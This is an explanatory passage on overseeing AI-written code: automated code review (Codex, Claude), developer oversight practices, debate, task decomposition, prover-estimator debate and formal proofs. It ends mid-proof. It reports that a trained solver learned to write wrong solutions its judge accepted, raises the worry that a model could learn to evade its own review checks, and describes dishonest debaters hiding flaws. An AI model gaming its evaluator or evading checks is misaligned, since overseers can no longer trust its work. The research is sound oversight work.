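Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught many important problems when given only the diff, but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. To compare the versions, experienced engineers judged whether each version's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects were correct and important.

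The same model learned both to write code and to review it. In a talk about the work, Trębacz said the training had to treat code written by humans and by AI alike, because agents write a growing share of all code. The published report doesn't describe the training data or rewards in detail.

It does explain why the reviewer differs from the automated checks that OpenAI uses to train models to write code. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, and their false alarms matter less because no developer has to read them. They can also use extra information about what a task requires. A reviewer working on real pull requests often has to guess what the developer intended, and loses the developer's trust if it guesses wrong.

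The reviewer comments on a pull request when its author marks it ready. Engineers can also run it on their own computers before submitting code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI chose precision over recall

Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a reviewer that wastes their time, however many bugs it finds. Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, for example, often found the suggestions of earlier AI reviewers shallow or noisy and ignored them, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026).

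OpenAI expresses the value of a comment as follows:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Even a correct comment can have negative value. For example, a comment about a typo in a researcher's private notebook may not be worth the time it takes to read.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pull requests each contain one severe bug, and a team can choose between two reviewers:

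| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 20% | 80% |
| Severe bugs reported | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 160 | about 6 |
| Comments to check | 200 | about 31 |
| Severe bugs missed | 10 | 25 |

If each comment takes 15 minutes to check, A's comments take 50 hours and B's take about eight. A team with only 20 hours can check 80 of A's comments and find about 16 real bugs, or check all of B's and find 25. To find more than 25 bugs with A, the team would have to check more than 125 of the 200 comments.

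A team with enough time might still do better with A. A makes 169 more comments than B and finds 15 more of the severe bugs, so each extra bug takes about 11 checks, or just under three hours. A bug that stopped the shop from taking payments would cost far more money than three hours of an engineer's time. For severe bugs, OpenAI's formula can therefore favour A, unless false alarms do a lot of harm. The case for B depends on engineers running out of time or patience, and they will probably stop reading comments carefully if they find that four out of five are wrong.

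OpenAI's *Harness engineering* calls human time and attention the company's "one truly scarce resource". Checking can also take much longer than 15 minutes. Trębacz described several Codex comments on her own code that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. If each check took an hour, each extra bug that A finds would require 11 hours of checking.

The right balance therefore differs between a payment system and a prototype. Developers can adjust it through `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions in the repository. OpenAI tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

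Reviewer B trades recall for precision and misses 25 severe bugs. If each comment concerns a different pull request, B leaves about 969 pull requests without a comment, and roughly one in 39 of those contains a severe bug. The rate before review was one in 20, so a clean result from B only about halves the risk.

### What the field data can show

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate can differ from precision because an author may ignore a correct but minor comment or make an unnecessary change in response to a wrong one. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but this excludes people who didn't react. Neither figure accounts for bugs that the reviewer missed. For example, authors could fix every bug that Reviewer B reported even if it missed half of the severe ones.

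Trębacz and colleagues tried to measure recall using problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new version found a large share of the serious ones, even with little computing time. The researchers acknowledge that the test includes only known problems. It therefore leaves out any bug that both versions missed.

Datadog's engineers came closer to testing Codex on bugs that human reviewers had missed. They had it review reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents. The engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than 10 of them, or about 22%. All of these changes had passed code review, so this is good evidence that Codex can find problems that reviewers overlook. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which could make a vague comment look more useful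 than it would have been. OpenAI does not report how many false alarms Codex raised in the test.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of open-source projects, found that developers resolved 54.8% of 2,267 review comments from Codex, 67.2% of those from the coding tool Cursor and 72.9% of those from GitHub's Copilot. A comment counts as resolved when someone marks the discussion as finished, even if no code changed. The tools also raised different kinds of issues, so the lower rate doesn't show that Codex is a worse reviewer. Functional defects accounted for 89% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18% of Copilot's, which more often concerned documentation or a different approach to the problem.

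Developers seldom explained why they left a comment unresolved. Only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions. In 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, in 67 the comment was wrong, and in another 114 the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure and found much lower figures. It studied suggestions that included replacement code, and counted one as adopted only if the author moved the code closer to it and the change remained in the merged version. Authors adopted 56.5% of suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. A suggestion might not count if the author fixed a real bug in a different way, so the AI reviewers could have been useful more often than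 16.6% implies. The figure also combines many companies' tools and is not a measurement of OpenAI's reviewer.

Anthropic has published figures for a comparable reviewer, which sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel and checks their findings before posting them. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this figure excludes any false alarms they ignored without marking. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

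### Telling the reviewer what the team knows

Many developers rejected comments because the reviewer didn't know that a choice was deliberate. Missing context can also hide real bugs. By July 2026, OpenAI was letting teams write their own review rules in `AGENTS.md` (Srikanth, 2026, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*). The weekly number of pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, leaving reviewers less time to gather context for each one.

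Under one rule, the reviewer looks for changes to the names of certain messages that Codex sends to other programs. If a developer renamed `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`, the code would still compile, but programs that rely on the old name would stop receiving the message. The online shop could add a similar rule requiring any code that changes a price to also delete the stored copy.

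In OpenAI's main test of this feature, the reviewer made 98% of the required comments when it had the rules, compared with 58.3% without them. The 98% applies only to problems that someone had foreseen and written a rule for. The test also included harmless changes that looked similar to these problems, but Srikanth doesn't report how many false alarms they caused. In internal use, a few narrow rules worked better than broad ones, which easily created noise.

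### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams might treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In her talk, Trębacz said this had already begun at OpenAI. They reply that the reviewer supports human judgement and is only one of several defences. OpenAI also tells customers to use it in addition to human review. The company monitors how often bugs get through, and it has seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix. It gives no numbers for this decline, and bugs that nobody has noticed yet would not appear in the data.

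The benefit of automated review can disappear if human reviewers become less careful. Suppose the shop's own reviewers catch 60% of severe bugs. Working alone, they would miss 20 of the 50 in the earlier example. If reviewer B goes first and leaves 25, they would miss only 10, provided they stayed as careful as before. But if they started to trust clean reviews and caught only 20% of the remaining bugs, they would miss 20 again. If they caught any fewer, the shop would be better off without B. This calculation assumes that the bugs B misses are no harder for people to find than the others. If they are harder, the benefit is smaller even when reviewers stay as careful.

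Some projects no longer get much human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests received no review. When pull requests were reviewed, automated agents did a substantial part of the work, and people often directed the agent without independently checking its code.

### One model as both writer and reviewer

Codex often reviews code that Codex wrote. A false assumption that a library function rounds prices up, for example, may lead the model to write a bug and later approve it. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that the model could learn to avoid its own checks when writing code.

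Trębacz and colleagues expect the reviewer to keep an advantage because finding a fault usually takes less work than writing a correct change. To test this, they compare its comments on human and AI-written code. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests may differ.

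This comparison is poorly suited to finding shared blind spots, because when the model overlooks its own mistake it makes no comment, so the mistake affects neither percentage. The test on known problems is more informative, and its result is less reassuring. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computing time. Luo and colleagues later found that GPT-5.6 Sol was worst at reviewing its own code, which is consistent with this result.

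Self-review is also common outside OpenAI. Zhong and colleagues found 928 discussions that began when an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code. Using a model from another company might help, though models trained on similar data could still make some of the same mistakes.

### How developers oversee agents

Code review is only part of how people keep agents under control. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the work with it and divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and did most of their checking afterwards.

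That checking was difficult because they had not written the code and there was so much of it. When they asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts too, so they had to read everything again. Most relied on shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, although one developer said that an agent sometimes ignored instructions and went "on a tangent".
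- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summaries and diagrams of it. A mistaken agent may write a mistaken summary.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but two agents can share a mistake.

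The developers checked code more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything that agents produce. That seems to describe the developers' situation accurately, but we can't tell from the interviews how many bugs the shortcuts let through.

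Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who now hand over several days of work may find it harder to rely on a quick look at the result.

### When the operator cannot read the code

Some people who run AI-written software can't review the code at all. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied one operator without formal software training who used agents to build a platform that helped a healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll. They interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

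The operator described each feature and approved the agent's plan before it wrote any code. After the tests passed, a second agent reviewed the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. She then tried the feature on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to real patient data. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question and compare their answers.

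This worked well for anything she could see. She could open a page and find out whether it did what she wanted. She could not see whether a backup was usable or whether a security audit had run to the end, so she depended on other software to tell her. That software failed in several ways:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
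- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If two out of ten checks crashed and the other eight passed, such a report would show 100%.
- A monitor mistook a long-running job for a failed one and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

Another reviewing agent would not necessarily have helped. The agents that built and reviewed the platform all used Claude models, so they may have missed the same problems. Even an independent reviewer would have been misled if it had relied on the 100% pass rate. Someone would have had to restore a backup and look at the records to find out whether the backups worked.

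Ferris and Bonilla also compared the operator's checks with four established sets of security guidance. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. This is impressive for someone without software training, but it measures only whether a check existed, and the incidents show that an existing check may not work. The case involves one person and one platform, and it cannot show that her methods led to fewer faults.

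Her most useful precaution was to recreate particular failures and confirm that the tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. A team could try the same with an automated code reviewer by adding known bugs to some pull requests and counting how many the reviewer reports. As with CriticGPT's training data, the result would depend on how closely the inserted bugs resembled real ones.

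## Debate and task decomposition

When an automated reviewer reports a bug in a large change, a person may still need an hour to check the report. Two methods proposed in 2018 are meant to leave people with only small questions that they can answer quickly. In a *debate*, two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge until they reach a point that the judge can check. In *task decomposition*, a person splits a judgement into parts for AI helpers to work on. The theoretical arguments for both methods are strong, but the few experiments on code have had mixed results.

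### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*:

1. Both models see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

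"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to find out how long the express service takes, rather than compare everything about the two places.

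Debate depends on the assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model whose opponent can expose its lies will win more often by being honest. After training, developers can use the model's answers without running a debate each time.

Some disputes need more steps. Suppose the online shop changes how it stores prices, and a program converts 1,024 price records to the new format. One model, the defender, claims that the converted prices add up to $50,000. The other, the challenger, says that this is wrong. The defender has to give separate totals for records 1 to 512 and 513 to 1,024, and the judge confirms that they add up to $50,000. If the overall total is false, at least one of the two smaller totals must be false too, and the challenger says which. The defender then splits that half in two, and so on:

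1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten halvings, the models' disagreement is narrowed to one record, which the judge can look up. Twice as many records would take only one more halving, and a million would take 20. A program could add up these prices instantly, but halving also works when each part needs human judgement. Irving and colleagues use halving to settle how many prime numbers lie below a huge limit.

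Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, makes the idea precise. Suppose the judge works in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Let H(*q*, *x*, *y*) mean that the judge sides with the defender on question *q* after reading the defender's statement *x* and the challenger's reply *y*. The defender can always win this short debate if

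∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*)

In words, there is a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever the challenger replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. A judge who checks one model's solution, with no opponent to criticise it, can settle only problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

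The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge answers the final small question correctly. Real models and judges don't meet these conditions, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of bits the judge needs to inspect in an ideal debate grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed amount of reading.

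### Splitting a judgement into parts

Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as a cycle:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, and the cycle starts again with better copies.

At first the model's copies give useless answers and the person does all the work. Once the model can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the model learned almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems, so these tests don't show whether people can split up real work well enough.

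Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which each agent trains on a reward model's scores and then helps people judge the next agent. For example, an agent that writes good tests could help people evaluate one that builds whole programs.

Small errors build up when a verdict depends on many checks. If each of 100 checks is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each check would have to be right 99.99% of the time. Alternatively, three helpers can do each check and take a majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the error rate per check falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance that all 100 results are right rises to 97%. But voting does not remove mistakes that copies of one model share.

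A debate needs fewer checks because it follows only one line of argument. Ten steps that are each correct 99% of the time are all correct about 90% of the time. Debate no longer needs fewer checks if the challenger doesn't know which half contains the mistake.

### One large pull request

Suppose the shop stores only the current price of each product. An agent submits a pull request that replaces this with a price history, in which every price has a start and end date. The change touches 140 files, and nobody on the team has time to read them all.

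With decomposition, the maintainer would list questions for helpers to answer. Does the conversion keep every price? Does all the code that reads prices use the new history? What happens if someone changes a price while the conversion is running? Can the shop return to the old version if something goes wrong? Helpers could split each question further, for example by checking one file at a time.

The weakness of task decomposition is that helpers answer only the questions they receive. If nobody asks what happens when two discounts overlap, every check could pass even though the shop has two valid prices for the same product on Saturday. A grading rubric has the same weakness. In a debate, the challenger can raise the overlap even if nobody listed it in advance.

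Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate over a large pull request might go. One model writes the code and the other reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library, and says that the library doesn't behave as the coder claims.
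4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.

The judge then only has to look up which version is running. This settles the dispute about that input but doesn't prove that the rest of the pull request is correct. To conclude that, the judge has to assume the reviewer raised the strongest objection it could find.

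Some disputes about the price history would narrow in this way, and others would not:

| Dispute | What the judge could check |
|---|---|
| The conversion loses prices that have no end date | One such record before and after the conversion |
| A product page still reads the old price | The line of code that fetches the price |
| Two employees who change a price at once can corrupt it | A test that makes both changes together, if someone can write one |
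| The new design will make later changes harder | No single fact |

The reviewer might argue that the design will become harder to maintain because each price will need a second record when the shop starts selling in euros. The judge could check how many files that change would affect, but would also have to decide how likely the shop is to sell in euros and whether easier sales reports are worth the extra work. Experienced maintainers could disagree about the design even if they agreed on all the facts.

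Irving and colleagues recognised this difficulty. A debater can summarise how all the considerations add up and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works if combining the considerations is as simple as addition, but it is unclear whether it works in general. They also want judges to reward a model for admitting that a question is too hard to settle, if it can defend that claim against its opponent. For many questions about how a design will age, this may be the best result a debate can give.

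### Experiments before 2025

The early experiments used models much weaker than today's, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. In the first, by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns to reveal. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels and 88.9% from the pixels revealed in a debate. In these debates, the second program had to choose its false digit at the start and keep it. When it could change digits, the program arguing for the true digit won only 74.4% of the time.

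In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested help from a single model using *sandwiching*, a design in which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. The ordinary people try to reach the experts' level with the model's help, and the researchers check their answers against the experts'. Participants answered questions within a time limit while chatting with an unreliable assistant. The instructions suggested asking it for quotations or arguments on both sides, and resetting it after a mistake because it seldom contradicted what it had already said. People with the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people alone.

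Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the clearest early benefit from debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
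|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

These figures exaggerate how useful debate would be for checking code. The debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, whereas a code reviewer can usually open the files but may still not understand them. Consultancy is also a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had hidden relevant evidence.

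Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers picked the consultant's side at random. But when judges could see the same material as the debaters, which is closer to code review, they did not consistently do better with debate than without help. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from showing judges evidence they lacked.

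Researchers at New York University tried debates about code with human judges who could not program. The judges had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

### How oversight scales

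A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the debaters may fail when the gap is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, and gave each player one Elo rating for general ability and another for skill at the game. Skill at the game rises with general ability, but changes little among models too weak to play or among those that have mastered it.

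They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would score about one point in 11 games. Developers could divide the gap into several steps, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, a game about hidden security holes, and 9.4% for a war game.

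Debate had the highest success rate, but the games differ in how often an overseer could win by luck, so the rates are hard to compare. The 10.0% for Backdoor Code is more relevant to software than the debate figure, and it is not encouraging. The rates fell further when the stronger model was more capable. All of them depend on how Engels and colleagues designed the games, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

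### Experiments on code in 2026

Only a few experiments from 2026 test debate on code, and most use short, self-contained problems. Early in the year Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from programming tasks and visual puzzles. They let each debater choose its own position, and the judge could decide that both were right or both were wrong. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges who saw the proposed solutions without any arguments generally did as well or better.

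The main problem was that the judge accepted wrong solutions. In programming tasks with two solutions from GPT-5-mini, the judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy, in which each model separately defended its own solution, and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

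The debates did help reveal unclear tasks, because when models disagreed about a solution, the task was often ambiguous. This led Elasky and Nakasako to check the benchmark, where they found broken tests in 171 of 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. The audits of SWE-bench found similar faults, so debate might be useful for checking a benchmark's tasks even when it doesn't help a judge pick the better answer.

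*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results in a later experiment, which used one proposed solution and a critic that was free to agree with it. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's F1 score (averaged over correct and incorrect solutions) compared with hearing only the proposer.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in points |
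|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, but in only one of the three on code. Debate's gain in that code pairing was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and the number of correct solutions they rejected barely rose. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

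Removing the later rounds, in which the models answered each other, made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, so a single critic may be enough for tasks like these. This is also a reason not to treat the result as strong support for debate, whose theoretical advantage comes from narrowing a dispute over many turns. The code tasks were programming-contest problems, which seldom need many turns. A pull request that changes 140 files might, but these experiments did not test one.

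*Adversarial Review* (2026) comes closer to ordinary software work because it uses real pull requests. A reviewing model lists the faults in a change, and a critic then checks whether each fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The critic can agree with the reviewer, so this is more like a second opinion than a contest. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people judge debates about large pull requests or long agent runs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

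### Training with debate, and human judges

Debate was originally meant for training models, and the best recent evidence for this use comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, and the critic received the remaining share. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

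Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model that trained on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but developers who lack correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding the later decline matters more.

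The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A short limit is more restrictive for code, since explaining a fault that involves several files may take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues list long records of coding agents' work among the tasks that need this kind of oversight, but did not test any.

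Human judges also have weaknesses. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In the main comparison, a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Accuracy after debate was still only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from random choice. When groups voted, with some members' votes weighted more heavily than others', accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

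Results for model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, but no type of reasoning protected them from arguments that exploited their biases. The number of judges using each type of reasoning was small.

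### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate (*Debate update*, 2020). They call this an *obfuscated argument*, and even a perfect judge would not solve the problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number with no publicly known factors. A quick test proves that it is not prime, so it must have factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has none below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest one cannot say which without finding a factor. Splitting the range further doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, but the problem was harder to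 recognise in their physics arguments.

In an obfuscated argument about the price history, the reviewing model might be almost sure that the conversion has a timing fault, because it has seen thousands of similar programs, but be unable to find or reproduce the fault. The coder divides the conversion into 1,024 parts and claims that each is correct. If the reviewer has to guess which half contains the fault at each of ten halvings, it will reach the faulty part in only one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge checks a correct part and sides with the coder.

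It would not help to let the reviewer win by claiming that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest reviewer could claim the same about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are fairly small or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Iterated amplification has the same problem because it also relies on splitting a question into parts.

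*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a partial solution that lets an honest debater win without unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a pull request, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

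### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, under which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. One model, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
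4. The prover splits that subclaim and the process repeats. At the end, a person judges the last small claim.

In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it predicts wrongly. In every round before the last, this error is the difference between the estimator's earlier probability and the probability implied by its new estimates.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, and both models can tell that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and objects that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and will lose 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero, so hiding the flaw no longer helps. If all ten subclaims were true and the prover could tell, it would gain 0.1 every time.

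An honest prover can still lose if its argument is too fragile. The guarantee requires *stability*, which limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ × ε of changing. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because their chances of being wrong can add up. If a conclusion is supported by three true pieces of evidence, any two of which would be enough, ρ is only 1.5, because at least two of them must be wrong to change it.

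Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds. With ten rounds and ρ = 1.5, it needs about 58 debates. If each round instead splits a claim into two halves that must both be true, ρ is 2 and training needs 1,024 debates, which is no better than guessing where the fault is. The price conversion has this structure if a single wrong record makes it unacceptable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the coder supply enough reliable tests that the code is likely to be correct even if the reviewer doubts any one of them. Such overlapping tests would make the argument more stable.

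The guarantee has other conditions:

- The prover must be able to answer all of its own subclaims correctly, and the final human judgement must be right.
- Each round can have only a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ* for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three and more than a billion for ten.
- Training must reach the intended balance between the two models, and the rewards favour correct answers only on average, so a judge may still get individual debates wrong.

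The rules reject an unstable argument even when it is true, so the shop might turn away a good pull request. That is safer than accepting a bad one, but the method could be useless if most real software arguments are unstable, and nobody knows how many are. The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, then found a protocol for this class of problems that is at least as good as any other that learns about human judgement only by asking questions.

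Claims that depend on every step being exactly right may need a different method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For the price history, a proof might establish that the conversion keeps every price, while the debaters argue about whether the design suits the shop.

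## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

A *formal proof* about a program is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check step by step, that the program behaves in a stated way on every allowed input. It suits claims that a single exception would disprove, such as that a conversion keeps every price. Experts used to need years to write such a proof for a serious program. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the software verification company Theorem. The proofs rule out crashes under certain conditions, but they don't show that the libraries do their jobs correctly.

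### From a specification to a checked proof

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a program must do. Suppose the online shop needs a function that sorts a list of prices, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no prices out of order. The table shows what happens as the specification gets stricter.

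| Specification | A wrong function that satisfies it | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list | [] |
| It is also as long as the input | Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | Drops repeated prices | [1, 3] |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None | |

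If *x* is the input and *y* the output, the last specification has two parts:

- *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ whenever position *i* comes before position *j*
- count(*v*, *y*) = count(*v*, *x*) for every value *v*

Tests can check both parts for particular lists, but a proof covers every list. Suppose the function sets the first price aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the first price in front of the earliest one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof works by induction on the length of the list:

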